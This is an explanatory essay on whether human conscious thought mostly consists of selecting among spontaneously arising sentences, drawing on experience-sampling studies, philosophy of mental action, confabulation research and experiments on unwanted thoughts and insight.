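# Does human conscious thought mostly consist of post-hoc selection among spontaneously generated utterances?

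## What the claim says and what it denies

Conscious thought is thinking that the thinker is aware of while it happens, whether in words, in images or in neither. On one view, parts of which have defenders in both philosophy and psychology, sentences come to mind on their own, out of processes the thinker knows nothing about, and conscious thought accepts or rejects them and explains the outcome afterwards. Most people would probably describe the opposite order, in which a person consciously considers a matter, comes to a view and then finds words for it.

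A friend asks you to dinner on Friday, and you hear yourself say, "I'd love to, but I'm swamped." You do have a lot of work that week, but the last dinner at this friend's house also went on far too long. Where did the sentence come from, and had you decided to refuse before you heard it?

### Three accounts of one reply

On the message-first account, you had something to convey before you had words for it, and it guided your choice of words. Psychologists of language call this the message, and here it was something like "no, but kindly, and because of work". Griffin (2024), in *Language Production*, describes speakers as typically aware of the ideas they want to express but unaware of the steps that turn those ideas into movements of the mouth. Levelt (1989), in *Speaking*, a founding work of the field, likewise puts the message before grammar, sounds and articulation. The account is compatible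 with "you hear yourself say", provided that what surprised you was the wording. You may not have known that you would say "swamped" rather than "snowed under", though you knew you were refusing.

An utterance is a stretch of speech, spoken aloud or silently to oneself. A candidate is a possible sentence, answer or option that has come to mind but that the thinker has not yet accepted or rejected. Generation is the process, mostly outside awareness, that produces candidates. Selection means accepting one candidate over others, or accepting or rejecting a single one. According to the selection account, the invitation set off generation before you had decided anything. "I'd love to" came up, and "Friday's difficult", and perhaps "Not again". You rejected "Not again" (selection that only rejects is a veto) and let through a friendly sentence that got you out of going. You refused by letting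 that sentence through, without having decided to refuse beforehand. The philosopher Daniel Dennett has a similar model in which many word-producers compete, which Real Sciences' *Dilemma of speech production* summarises.

On the after-the-fact account, only one candidate sentence arose, and you said it immediately. The conscious work began later, when your sister asked why you were staying in on Friday and you told her that you had too much to do. You sincerely put that answer together on the spot from what you know about yourself and from the sentence you had heard yourself say.

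The example can confuse because the reply to your friend already includes a reason. "I'm swamped" may be an excuse, and you may know it is. The reason that distinguishes the accounts is the one you would give in good faith to someone you didn't need to be polite to, such as the sister.

| Account | Could you have stated the gist before speaking? | Did alternatives come to mind? | Is the reason you later give in good faith the true one? |
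|---|---|---|---|
| Message-first | Yes | Not necessarily; perhaps other wordings of the same refusal | Usually, if the reason was part of what led you to the message |
| Selection | No, or only vaguely, until a candidate came | Yes | It may be true of why you let the sentence through, but not of why it came |
| After-the-fact | No | Usually not | Only if your guess about yourself happens to be right |

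Remembering the last invitation you turned down will not tell you which row describes you, because on any of the three accounts you might now feel that you had meant it all along. The predictions in the column about reasons are also the loosest. Someone can know exactly what she means to say and be wrong about what made her want to say it, so a false reason would be much weaker evidence against the message-first account than a missing gist would be.

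The accounts are also less mutually exclusive than a table makes them seem. A speaker might have a message and still choose among wordings for it. The message itself might have arisen spontaneously, since the message-first account doesn't require you to have chosen to want an evening at home. It does require that the gist came before the words and guided them.

That requirement is harder to apply to silent speech. Suppose that on the way home you say to yourself, "I ought to see them more often." If you already knew you thought so, it is unclear what you gained by telling yourself, and if you didn't, it is unclear how you could have meant to say it. Jorba sets out this puzzle in *Do we know what we think before saying it to ourselves?* and answers that thought and inner speech can be related in more than one way. A thought may remain wordless. It may be complete without words and then gain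 something from being put into them, much as naming an emotion can change how one knows it. Or the silent sentence may be the thought, with nothing before it. The selection account needs words that come with no gist before them, and only this last case fits. Jorba allows that all of these occur. If so, neither the message-first account nor its rivals will cover all silent thinking.

### Four claims and a frequency

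The question whether human conscious thought mostly consists of post-hoc selection among spontaneously generated utterances packs together several claims. Each can be true while others are false:

1. The words claim: conscious thought is mostly in sentences.
2. The arrival claim: the sentences arrive unchosen.
3. The selection claim: conscious thought contributes by selecting among several of them.
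4. The timing claim: the selection, and the reasons for it, come after the sentence is formed.

According to the words claim, conscious thought is mostly inner speech, which is silent speech that a person experiences as their own. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes inner speech as the silent conversation with the self that many people report, which leaves room for people who report little or none. You might have responded to the invitation with a picture of your friend's dining table and a sinking feeling instead of words. If so, the words claim fails for that moment, but the rest of the view could survive if "utterances" were replaced with a broader term, since images can also arise unbidden and people can dismiss them.

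The arrival claim has content only if it means that sentences come to mind without being guided by what the thinker is trying to do. If "unchosen" means only that nobody picked out the sentence before it came to mind in some form, the claim is trivially true, because picking out a sentence already requires having it in mind. In that sense, every sentence anyone has ever thought was unchosen, including the last line of a long proof.

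Frankfort (2022), in *Action and Reaction*, illustrates the difference with two examples. In the first, someone notices new leaves in a park and the words "Spring's starting" pop up. They lead by association to spring bulbs, then to the bulbs she planted last autumn, and finally to a resolution to check the garden. In the second, someone wants to know whether to take an umbrella. She asks herself whether it looks like rain, judges that it might, and decides to take it. Both sequences end in an intention, but in the umbrella case the aim of settling a question holds the series together from the start. For Frankfort, that makes the silent sentences things she does rather than things that happen to her. A defender of the arrival claim could point out that she may not have chosen the words of any of them beforehand, but what matters about the case is the aim that connects them.

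The arrival claim could also be true of much inner speech but false of the reply you gave your friend. *Why Inner Speech Is Agentially Diminished (2026)* points out that a speaker with a listener has to take turns, make sense and avoid giving offence, while a person talking silently to herself is under no such pressure. We typically intend to say something before we say it aloud, but often have no such intention before we say it silently.

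"Spontaneous" also does not mean "random" here. Gregory, the philosopher Frankfort is answering, thinks that most inner speech is an automatic reaction that is sensitive to the situation and to the person's other mental states. A reply that nobody chose may still suit you very well, and may even express what you want better than a considered one.

According to the selection claim, several candidate utterances arise, and conscious thought contributes the choice among them. The after-the-fact account conflicts with the first part of this claim, since on that account usually only one candidate arises and is used. People who feel that their sentences "just come" sometimes confuse the two accounts, but evidence that speakers usually have a single candidate would support the after-the-fact account and count against the selection claim.

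The idea that conscious thought only chooses among options conflicts with deliberation, which is conscious thinking, directed at a question, that can change the answer. Frankfort identifies deliberation by its purpose, such as reaching a decision or solving a problem, and gives the example of a diner who studies a menu and silently asks what is in season and whether the fish will be any good so far from the sea. Her questions plausibly affect which options come up. If they do, conscious thought helps generate the options as well as choose among them. The definition used here is stricter than Frankfort's because it requires that the thinking can change the answer. A man who was always going to order the steak could spend five minutes over the menu, apparently trying to decide, but under the stricter definition he would not be deliberating.

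The timing claim is almost trivially true of selection, because nobody can choose among sentences that do not yet exist. It could still be false of a particular reply if you chose what to convey before you had words for it. The claim that the reasons also come after the sentences is substantial. You might have decided, the day before your friend asked, to keep Friday evening for work, and then your reason would be a day older than your sentence.

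The word "mostly" adds a fifth claim, about frequency. The other four might describe some of what people think without describing most of it. A single unplanned remark shows that spontaneous utterances happen, and one careful decision about an umbrella shows that the opposite happens too, but neither is much evidence of the proportion. The answer may also depend on whether one counts sentences or considers their consequences. Suppose that nineteen in twenty silent sentences are idle reactions and the twentieth is part of an effort to settle something. Most sentences would then be reactive, but the remaining twentieth might include those with which a person weighed three job offers. Part of Frankfort's complaint against Gregory is that an account of inner speech that omits such sentences omits the ones people care about most.

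### Two senses of "post-hoc"

"Post-hoc" means "after the event", and the event here could be either the formation of a sentence or an action. Selection is post-hoc in the first sense if candidate sentences form first and you choose among them afterwards, perhaps a fraction of a second later and before you speak. An explanation is post-hoc in the second sense if, for example, you refuse to do something and work out why only when your sister asks.

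Suppose you had three replies in mind, chose "I'm swamped" because it was the kindest, and told your sister that this was why you chose it. You selected the reply after generating it, and your explanation was a true report of a reason you had at the time. Now suppose you knew before speaking that you would refuse and mention work, so the message-first account is right about the sentence. But the memory of the last such evening had turned you against this one without your noticing, and you sincerely told your sister that the reason was work. You invented that explanation afterward, although you hadn't selected among candidate replies.

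So whether people pick from a stream of ready-made sentences is a separate question from whether the reasons they later give are honest or accurate, and evidence about one is not evidence about the other. The distinction matters because the best-known argument in this area concerns explanation. According to Sackur (2026), in *Introspection*, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson held that people typically lack access to the processes behind their judgments and offer plausible but inaccurate accounts instead. One can accept this view and still hold that speakers know what they are about to say.

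Introspection is finding out about your own mind by attending to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) contrasts it with methods anyone could use to learn about you, such as watching your face or noting patterns in your past behaviour. If you remember turning down a friend's dinner invitations three times running and conclude that you dislike the dinners, you have probably learned something true, but not by introspection, because your sister could have learned it the same way.

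Philosophers disagree about whether people know even their own inner speech by introspection. Dennett and Carruthers hold that we interpret our inner speech to learn what we are thinking. Vicente and Jorba (2018), in *How Far Does the User-Illusion Go?*, reply that we can know its content by introspection, and that a speaker usually knows what she meant even when she is wrong about the exact words she used. If Dennett and Carruthers are right, the thinker learns even the gist of a silent sentence afterwards. The gist would then be a third thing that comes late, in addition to the choice of the sentence and the reasons for it.

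A confabulation is a sincere but false explanation of one's own behaviour. Jefferson (2018), in *Confabulation, Rationalisation and Morality*, defines it slightly differently, as an ill-grounded claim. Such claims are normally false, but one could be true by accident. So a correct answer to your sister would not by itself show that you had access to your reason, because you might have guessed.

Jefferson also separates explaining oneself from justifying oneself, which people tend to do together. In her example, a person walks past a beggar in the rain and later reflects that the money would only have gone on drugs. If he offers this as the reason he kept walking, he is explaining himself, and may well be confabulating. He could instead admit that he was cold and did not want to dig out his wallet, and add that keeping the money happened to be right anyway. That is a justification, good or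 bad, and it gives no false account of his motives. Similarly, you could tell your sister that you could not face another long evening and that you did also have work to do. Neither statement would be a confabulation, even though you made both after the event.

A person's "true reason" can mean either the consideration they acted on or why that consideration counted as a reason for them. *Verbal Reports and 'Real' Reasons* argues that people are often right about the first but largely unaware of the second. You may really have refused because of your work, without realizing that it would have mattered much less to you if the last dinner had ended at ten. An observer who learned about the long dinner and called "I was too busy" a fabrication would be going too far, because you correctly named the consideration you acted on and hadn't been asked why it mattered so much.

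## How much conscious thought is in words

If conscious thought consists mostly of sentences, a researcher who interrupts people at random should usually catch them partway through one. The psychologist Russell Hurlburt has interrupted people this way for decades, using a method he calls descriptive experience sampling.

### Catching thoughts with a beeper

*Toward a Phenomenology of Inner Speaking* (Hurlburt, Heavey and Kelsey, 2013) describes the method, called Descriptive Experience Sampling. A participant carries a beeper that goes off at random about six times during an ordinary day. Each time, she jots down what she was experiencing in the instant before the beep. Within 24 hours, the investigators interview her about these moments in what they call an expositional interview, and they discourage general remarks about how she usually thinks. She typically repeats the cycle on three to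 eight more days.

The repetition trains participants, who do poorly at first. In a typical first interview, a participant reports that she was "saying" something to herself, changes this to "thinking" it when questioned, and ends up unsure what was there at all. The investigators use her confusion to teach her what to look for next time, without trying to settle what happened in that moment.

One participant, Brian, was in much the same position as the reluctant dinner guest. When the beeper went off, he was working out what he might tell a friend who was about to call and ask him to hang out, and was silently saying "I don't want to go" for the second time. Another participant, Angela, had just spotted a Thai restaurant from her car and was silently exclaiming "Thai food!"

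The most useful figures come from a 2008 study by Heavey and Hurlburt, which drew a more representative sample than the group's other work. They gave 407 undergraduates a questionnaire about psychological symptoms, sorted them into ten bands by score and picked three people at random from each band. Each of these thirty contributed about ten sampled moments. Inner speech was present in 26 percent of the moments, with individual rates ranging from zero, for five people, to 75 percent. A later study by Mihelic found no inner speech in the samples of six of its 21 volunteers.

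Some of the five students who reported no inner speech probably do have an inner voice now and then, since each was sampled only ten times. Someone who speaks inwardly in one waking moment out of ten has about a 35 percent chance of reporting no inner speech in ten samples. But chance alone is unlikely to explain the differences between students. If all thirty had the same true rate of 26 percent, probably only one or two would have reported none.

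Other methods find far more words. In an early study described in the review *Inner Speech*, college students filled in a short questionnaire each time a beeper sounded and reported "interior monologue" in roughly three-quarters of samples. Hurlburt thinks untrained people report so much of it because they assume that thinking is talking to oneself. The case of "Jane" in *What goes on in the resting-state?* fits that explanation. Before sampling, she believed that 90 or 95 percent of her experience was in words. Words, or even hints of words, appeared in only 14 percent of her sampled moments in daily life and 25 percent in a brain scanner.

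Errors can also occur in the other direction. According to *Comparing incomparables*, a critique of the method, investigators count a participant's recollection of an experience, as interpreted by interviewers and then reinterpreted among themselves, rather than the experience itself. A participant could also learn from the interviews that "I was just thinking it" is an acceptable answer. Ordinary questionnaires typically ask people how often they talk to themselves, on a scale from "never" to "very often", but nobody knows what share of moments "very often" represents. The lower figures seem more credible to the extent that training improves people's reports, but nobody has an independent measure to check them against.

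### Thoughts without words or images

Much of Jane's thinking had neither words nor pictures in it. In *Unsymbolized thinking*, Hurlburt and Akhter (2008) define the term as the experience of an explicit, differentiated thought that includes no words, images or other symbols. One of their participants, Abigail, was wondering whether a friend would pick her up in his car or his pickup truck, but she experienced no words or images of the friend or the vehicles. Charlene was planning a statistics lecture and deciding between Census Bureau figures and made-up data from the previous semester. She was weighing the realism of the census figures against the time she would need to explain them, again without words or images.

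People who report thoughts without words or pictures behave differently in interviews from people who report inner speech. One participant, Evelyn, had been watching a commercial for an internet provider and wondering whether it was cheaper than her own. She worded this thought in four slightly different ways during the interview, all with the same meaning, whereas people who report inner speech quickly become confident about their exact words and stick to them. Evelyn also looked helpless as she described the experience, as if she knew it sounded odd, but she kept to her description when the interviewer asked whether she might have been thinking in words or pictures.

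In *The Nature of Unsymbolized Thinking*, Vicente and Martínez-Manrique say that people report thought without words or images in 22 percent of sampled moments, with individuals ranging from none to 80 percent and a quarter of people reporting none. Carruthers suggested that these reports may be confabulations, and that people use words or images without noticing them. Hurlburt and colleagues suspect that people more often make the opposite mistake, reporting words because they assume thinking is inner talk. Vicente and Martínez-Manrique add that the same people report inner speech at some moments and wordless thought at others, and it is unclear why they would be right about the first but wrong about the second. Participants are also typically surprised by what they find, which would be strange if they were making it up to fit their beliefs.

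These replies are good but not decisive. Words could be faint at some moments and clear at others, and someone could reliably notice only the clear ones. Hurlburt and Akhter do not rule this out, because they describe what people experience and take no position on whether unnoticed words lie behind it.

This disagreement hardly matters for the selection account, though, because conscious thought cannot accept or reject a sentence that the thinker is unaware of. If Abigail's wondering did involve a hidden sentence, that sentence was part of generation, and the thought she was aware of still had no words.

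Vicente and Martínez-Manrique explain unsymbolized thinking as inner speech that the person aborts before sending any commands to the speech muscles. This leaves the content of the sentence without its sound, much as when a single word is on the tip of the tongue. Their main evidence is how precisely people can put these thoughts into words. A participant named Dorothy, dragging her feet down a hallway, had a wordless thought, which "it sounds like an old lady" captured better than "I sound like an old lady". They conclude that her thought already had something like English grammar. That seems hasty, because the two sentences are also about different things, a noise and Dorothy, and a thought with no grammar might still distinguish a noise from a person. If they are right, however, the message-first account gains some support, since a person could have a definite thing to say, and be aware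 of it, without ever reaching the words.

### People who report little or no inner voice

Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024) compared people who report a lot of inner speech with people who report little. Those who reported little did worse on a test of verbal working memory, which requires holding words in mind for a short time, and were slower and less accurate at judging whether words rhyme. Silently sounding out words makes both tasks easier, so the results suggest that the two groups differ in more than how they describe themselves.

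Nedergaard and Lupyan went further and concluded that some people have no inner speech at all, a condition they named anendophasia. *Are There Really People With No Inner Voice?*, a commentary on their paper, calls that conclusion unfounded. The objection is reasonable, because people who do worse at rhymes might have a weak inner voice or seldom use it. But the claim that conscious thought consists mostly of words is still false for people who rarely think in words, even if they could say a sentence silently when asked.

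### Reasoning without language

Some of the strongest evidence that people can think without words comes from those who have lost most of their language. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues) reviews studies of global aphasia, which damages both speaking and understanding and can leave a person with only a few words. Some people with aphasia this severe can still play chess, do arithmetic, reason about cause and effect, and handle complicated social situations.

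Playing chess includes considering moves and choosing one, so these patients show that this kind of thinking can go on without sentences. People with intact language may still normally use sentences for it. The patients also learned chess and arithmetic while they had language, so their abilities are not evidence that a person could acquire such skills without it.

Brain imaging studies test something closer to ordinary thinking. Mahowald and colleagues describe a network of areas in the frontal and temporal lobes, typically on the left, that responds when people listen to, read or produce sentences. It does not respond reliably when healthy adults do arithmetic, reason logically, try to understand a computer program or work out what somebody else is thinking. If people were silently talking their way through these problems in full sentences, we would expect the network to respond. Scans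 might miss a few stray words, and people may talk themselves through a decision such as whether to leave a job much more than through a short logic problem in a scanner. Still, anyone defending the claim that conscious thought is mostly in words would especially want to find sentences in logical reasoning.

### The case for thoughts that need words

Carruthers offers a reason to doubt that thoughts without words or images are ever conscious. He holds that we learn what we are thinking by interpreting our inner speech. As Jorba explains, this view rests on the idea that a thought becomes available to the mind as a whole only when it is attached to something perceptual, such as the sound of a sentence. Jorba objects that this does not explain visual and spatial thoughts or the reports from beeper studies. Images are less of a problem for Carruthers than unsymbolized thoughts, because images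 are also perceptual. He would have to explain away Abigail's and Charlene's reports, which is presumably why the confabulation hypothesis matters to him.

Frankfort (2024), in *Inner speech and the nature of conscious thought*, ties thought to words more tightly, though only for some thinking. On his thinking-as-speaking thesis, when we deliberately try to reach a decision or a conclusion in words, we are speaking to ourselves, and producing the sentence helps to determine what the thought is. He argues that it makes no sense to suppose that the thought was in the thinker's head before she spoke. In this respect such thoughts are like promises, which nobody has made until they say or write something that counts as promising. On Frankfort's view, someone who says inwardly "Right, I'll take the umbrella" can decide by saying it.

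Many views are possible between this position and the idea that inner speech simply repeats a finished thought. Vicente, in *Speaking for Thinking*, disputes the usual assumption that what we tell ourselves has exactly the same content as an earlier wordless thought. Putting a thought into words may change its content.

Frankfort's thesis differs at least as much from the selection account as from the message-first account. He denies that a ready-made thought comes before the words, so in a sense the thinker has the answer only once she has said it, which might seem to support the selection account. But he also holds that an intention causes and guides the inner sentence from its conception to its silent articulation, whereas on the selection account the thinker chooses among sentences that arose on their own.

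The thesis does not raise the estimate of how much thinking is verbal, either. Frankfort grants at the outset that not all thinking involves language, and titles his chapter on unsymbolized thinking "An inconvenient fact". Charlene's choice between two data sets is particularly inconvenient because she was consciously trying to settle a question, and speaking to oneself should matter most in that kind of thinking. A single report like hers could be mistaken, but together with the chess players who have almost no language, it makes it hard to defend a general rule that deciding requires inner speech.

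### How far the claim shrinks

The 26 percent figure is a share of all sampled moments, and not every waking moment contains a thought. Hurlburt's group finds five common kinds of experience: inner speech, mental images, unsymbolized thinking, feelings and sensory awareness, such as attending to the warmth of a cup. *Measuring the Frequency of Inner-Experience Characteristics by Self-Report* (Heavey, Moynihan and colleagues, 2019) reports that each occurs in roughly a quarter of samples or more, and one moment can contain several. Feelings and sensory awareness are not thinking in the sense relevant here. That leaves inner speech at 26 percent, unsymbolized thinking at 22 and images at 25 or more. If these never overlapped, words would be present in a little over a third of thinking moments. Excluding images as well, on the ground that many are idle pictures, raises the share to just over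 half. Overlaps would raise both figures somewhat.

If the beeper studies are roughly right, a claim about verbal thought alone applies to between a third and a half of conscious thinking. Even if every silent sentence came to mind spontaneously and was only then accepted or rejected, this process would probably not make up most conscious thought. It could if the older figure of three-quarters is right.

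Few people are also close to the average. One participant, Fayth, was speaking inwardly at 17 of her 18 beeps, so considering only verbal thought excludes almost none of her sampled experience, but it excludes nearly all of it for the students who had no inner speech in any sample.

The claim fits Charlene badly even if "utterances" is replaced with a broader term. She was choosing between two data sets she already knew and actively comparing their merits, which sounds more like deliberation than like judging whatever happened to come to mind.

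## Thoughts that arrive without being chosen

Charlene already had both data sets in mind when the beeper interrupted her, but that does not explain how they came to mind. The arrival claim, that candidates come to mind unchosen, is trivially true if it means only that nobody can choose a thought before having it. Some philosophers nevertheless conclude from this fact that people do much less of their thinking than they suppose.

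### The regress argument

Suppose you choose to think that Lisbon lies west of Madrid. The argument that you could not have thought this for the first time by choice runs as follows:

1. To choose this thought, you must intend to think exactly that Lisbon lies west of Madrid, and not just to think something about Lisbon.
2. An intention to think exactly that must include the content "Lisbon lies west of Madrid", since otherwise it would not differ from an intention to think something else.
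3. If you have that content in mind, you have already thought it.
4. So you cannot think it for the first time by choosing to.

Any series of chosen thoughts has to start with one that nobody chose. If you had chosen to have a thought's content in mind the first time, that choice would have needed an intention with the same content, which you would have had to choose too, and so on without end.

Upton and Brent (2018), in *Meditation and the scope of mental action*, describe this as a problem for the standard theory of action, according to which an event is an action only if an intention to do that sort of thing starts and sustains it. The theory works well for bodily movements, because intending to raise your arm is different from raising it, but intending to think something looks very much like thinking it.

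*Memory as Skill* (Goldwasser, 2021) reconstructs a dilemma from the philosopher Galen Strawson about intending to think a thought. If your intention includes the content, the thought came before the choice. If it doesn't, you only intended to think something or other, and you had to wait and see what came. As an example of the second case, Strawson sets himself to think something, without knowing what, and finds he has thought that swifts live their lives on the wing.

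The conclusion applies only to the first time someone has a thought, and people often choose to think something again. Peacocke's *Mental Action* gives the example of someone silently reciting the American pledge of allegiance, guiding her thoughts towards the right words and correcting herself if she strays.

The third premise matters most for the selection account. Abigail's wordless wondering about her friend's car suggests that a person may be able to have a content in mind without having a sentence for it. If so, a thinker could start with an unchosen gist and use it to find the words. The regress argument would then apply only to the gist, and the message-first account would survive even if the argument were sound. Experiments on speech are needed to determine whether speakers have such a gist.

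Most critics attack the first premise instead, arguing that you can choose a thought by describing it, without knowing its content in advance. *Strawson's Case for Mental Passivity* (Seli, 2017) gives the example of setting out to think of the fastest way to the post office without yet knowing that it is the Main Street express bus. If you already knew the answer, you would have nothing to work out, so the argument rules out a kind of control that nobody could want when trying to answer a question.

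### Strawson's mental ballistics

*Mental ballistics* (Strawson, 2003) argues that people do little when they think. Strawson counts setting your mind to a problem, concentrating and keeping your attention on it as mental actions, but he thinks the answer then arrives by itself. He compares having a thought to falling after you have jumped off a wall, and to the growth of a tree you have planted.

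Seli replies that by this standard almost nothing would be an action. When you raise your arm, nerves and muscles carry out the movement in ways you do not control, yet raising your arm is a standard example of an action. Upton and Brent make a related point about the wall, arguing that if you jumped in order to reach the ground, then falling is something you did, by jumping.

Part of this dispute is about how broadly to use the word "action", and the arrival claim does not depend on that. The important question is whether the thinker's aims affect what comes to mind. Strawson accepts that they can, and says that setting your mind to a problem may be part of what causes the thought that follows. His view therefore gives little support to the idea that sentences arrive regardless of what the thinker is trying to do.

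The dart comparison also fits a single thought better than a train of thought. A player can't correct a dart in flight, but can aim the next one differently after seeing the first land too far to the left. Similarly, each thought that arrives while someone works through a problem can affect what she looks for next.

Strawson also appeals to his own experience, in which thinking feels like waiting for content to arrive. Seli suspects that Strawson's beliefs about thinking may have shaped this experience. In an experiment by Lynn and colleagues, people read essays arguing against free will and then performed a task that indirectly measures the sense of control. People usually perceive the time between a deliberate action and its result as shorter than it is, and this shortening was weaker after the essays. The experiment tested bodily movements, not thoughts, so it makes Seli's suspicion plausible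 but doesn't confirm it. The same suspicion applies to people who believe they are in charge of their thoughts and also feel in charge of them.

### A city, a tune and a multiplication

If someone asks you to name a city beginning with M, you might think of Madrid. You don't choose it over Manila or Melbourne, which you probably don't consider. But you do choose to answer, and you keep the letter and the category in mind. If asked for a river instead, you might think of the Mississippi.

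The philosopher Alfred Mele discusses a harder version of this task in *Mental action* (2009). According to Mele, you cannot, strictly speaking, try to think of seven animal names beginning with "g", but you can try to bring it about that you think of seven. You do this by keeping your attention on the task and silently counting the names that occur to you. Each name arrives unchosen, but you would be unlikely to reach seven without trying.

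You can also influence what arrives. If Madrid seems too easy, you can reject it, picture a map of Africa and wait for Marrakesh or Maputo. Seli reports that Mele remembers what he had for dinner in a similar way, by asking himself what else he did that day. If "Minnesota" comes to mind, it may feel wrong before you have worked out that it is a state. *Remembering as a mental action* treats such feelings as a second kind of control over memory, alongside deliberate checking.

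The aim can even affect what the thought is. In Peacocke's example, you are looking for a name for your dog and think "Freddie". Because you were looking for a name, you have also thought that Freddie is a possible name for the dog. Someone who happened to think "Freddie" on the bus would have the same word in mind without having that thought. A list of the words that passed through a person's mind would therefore leave out part of what she was thinking.

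A tune stuck in the head fits the arrival claim much better. Peacocke lists hearing the same song repeatedly in imagination among the things that tend to happen without our doing anything. You didn't ask for the tune, it doesn't answer any question you had, and deciding to stop it often fails. Still, you may have some influence over how long it stays. Upton and Brent point out that meditators practise noticing when their attention has drifted and returning it to something like the breath. They regard clearing the mind as a type of action that Strawson overlooks, since its purpose is to remove thoughts.

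You could also play the same tune in your head on purpose, so you can't tell from the content alone whether you are doing something. A review of the collection *Mental Actions* describes Brian O'Shaughnessy's argument that trying to remember a name is one event that causes another, the remembering, whereas when you deliberately talk to yourself in silence, the trying and the talking are not separate in this way. If he is right, Strawson's picture of waiting fits memories and solutions better than it fits deliberate inner speech, which is the kind of thought the selection account most needs it to fit.

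Multiplying 47 by 36 in your head combines the two kinds of case. You might decide to split 36 into 30 and 6. "Six sevens" immediately brings "forty-two" to mind, with no effort and no alternatives. You get 282 for 47 times 6, remember it while you work out that 47 times 30 is 1,410, and add the two to get 1,692. You chose the method and the order of the steps, and you could have gone back to check any of them. The partial answers came automatically, and you had no choice about which number was correct. Seli describes dividing 1,216 by 8 in much the same way.

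Little in this calculation looks like selection. One number came up at each step, and you used it. The automatic steps also depended on past effort, since you know "forty-two" because you practised it. Goldwasser argues that remembering in general is a skill people gain control over through practice. One of his examples is a man known as SF, who could at first reliably repeat about seven digits. After 20 months of training he could repeat 79, having learned to group digits into familiar units such as running times, so that 4, 3, 5 became a mile in 4 minutes 35 seconds. SF could not choose what came to mind at the moment of recall, but his training had made the right digits more likely to appear.

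### Where new ideas come from

The claim that thoughts arrive without being chosen seems more plausible for new ideas, which often surprise the people who have them, than for multiplication tables and city names, which are already in memory. In *Mechanisms for constrained stochasticity* (2018), the philosopher Peter Carruthers says that new ideas generally enter consciousness without warning and that the processes producing them are unconscious. He asks why they are nevertheless usually relevant. An idea can arise by chance, in the sense that no rational train of thought led to it, and still be about the problem you wanted to solve.

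He proposes two mechanisms. One explains the ideas that come to you in the shower or while you walk the dog. Whatever you are doing partly activates memories and associations, most of which remain unconscious. A brain network compares them with your standing goals, and a memory or association that seems relevant enough can attract your attention. The idea then appears to come from nowhere, although you probably wouldn't have had it if you didn't care about the problem.

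The other mechanism produces ideas on demand, such as unusual uses for a brick. You search your memory for things people do with objects, keeping the brick in mind. The obvious answers, like building a wall, tend to become active first, and attention can suppress them before you are aware of them. Random variations in brain activity then affect which less obvious answer you become aware of.

Carruthers offers this as a possible account of creativity and has no direct evidence for it, though it fits the finding that people with greater creative achievements tend to be worse at ignoring irrelevant things around them. If he is right, new ideas arrive unchosen and the thinker then evaluates them consciously, much as the selection account requires. But the thinker's goals would already have helped determine which ideas became conscious, and some ideas would have been rejected without the thinker's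 knowledge, so conscious thought would be selecting from options it had helped to shape.

### Told not to name a picture

The psychologist Ezequiel Morsella and colleagues devised the Reflexive Imagery Task to test whether people can prevent an unwanted word from coming to mind. *The reflexive imagery task* (Cho, Dou and colleagues, 2018) describes the original version, in which participants read the instruction "Don't Think of the Name of the Object", then saw a line drawing for four seconds and pressed a button if they silently said the name anyway. They did so on 86 percent of trials, after about a second and a half on average. Two later studies found rates of 87 and 73 percent.

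Cho and colleagues then made the task less direct. They showed 45 students pairs of drawings for six seconds each and asked them to look at a cross between the two and not think of either drawing's name. The students reported thinking of at least one name on 78 percent of trials and both names on 35 percent. A second experiment with different participants gave similar results.

Less automatic mental operations also occur against instructions, though less often. Yankulova, Zacher and colleagues (2022), in *Insuppressible cognitions in the reflexive imagery task*, review a version of the task in which people tried not to name an object or count the letters in its name, but did both on about 30 percent of trials. In another version, people learned a rule from the children's game Pig Latin, which turns "car" into "ar-cay", and then tried not to apply it to the words they saw, but did so about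 40 percent of the time.

All these rates depend on what participants report, and participants might press the button because they think the experimenters expect it. Several checks make this unlikely to explain the whole effect. When participants also had to judge whether the unwanted name rhymed with a word they were holding in mind, they were right more than 80 percent of the time, which would be hard without having the name in mind. Common names also came up more often than rare ones, and few participants would know to fake that.

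A bigger limitation is that telling people not to think of an object's name reminds them that it has one. The original study included a condition without any instruction to name the objects or avoid naming them, and people named them on 99 percent of trials. But Cho and colleagues acknowledge that mentioning the possibility of silent naming makes it more likely. We therefore can't infer from these rates how often people silently name the cups and chairs around them on an ordinary day.

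The task also shows how much an unwanted thought can depend on what a person is prepared to do. Cho and colleagues cite an old observation by the psychologist Narziss Ach that when someone ready to add is presented with five and three, "eight" comes to mind. If the person were ready to subtract, it would presumably be "two". In the picture task, the experimenters' words make people ready to name things, and the name comes to mind even though they are trying to avoid it. This is good evidence that a word can arrive against the thinker's wishes, but the word is a single familiar one and a predictable response to the drawing and the instruction. The rates fall to 30 or 40 percent for anything more complicated. The participants could still refrain from saying the unwanted names aloud.

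### Feeling a solution approach

If answers simply arrived, people should have little sense of when one was coming. Metcalfe and Wiebe (1987) tested this in *Intuition in Insight and Noninsight Problem Solving*, using routine algebra problems, such as factoring 16y² − 40yz + 25z², and insight puzzles, which people tend to solve all at once. In one puzzle, ten circles form a triangle that points up, and the solver has to make it point down by moving only three of them. Every 15 seconds, participants rated how "warm" they were, meaning how close they felt to a solution.

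The ratings rose gradually as people approached the answer to an algebra problem, but on the insight puzzles they stayed low until shortly before the solution and then jumped. People could also predict fairly well which algebra problems they would solve, but their predictions for the insight puzzles were of little use.

The contrast suggests that people can follow their own progress when they work through steps they know, and that some solutions come without warning. But an unconscious search of the kind Carruthers describes could have been getting closer to the solution without making anyone feel warmer. Also, because the ratings were taken 15 seconds apart, a rise that lasted five seconds would look like a jump.

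Even the sudden solutions came to people who had taken on the problem and kept looking at the circles, trying to turn the triangle over. Once they had an idea, they could test it, and if moving those three circles didn't work, they could reject it and go on looking.

### How much of thinking is steered

People do not choose the exact content of a new thought in advance, whether it is a city, a partial product or the solution to a puzzle. But they can choose the question, the constraints and the cues, and decide whether to accept an answer or keep looking. The claim that thoughts arrive without being chosen is therefore true of single thoughts but false of a sequence of thoughts guided by a person's question. Determining whether the extra thinking changes the answer requires evidence about reasoning.

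It is less clear how much conscious thought belongs to such sequences. Peacocke mentions the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who has argued from empirical research that two-thirds of our conscious mental life is not active. If that is roughly right, most of what passes through people's minds is more like the stuck tune than the multiplication, and the arrival claim would be true of it.

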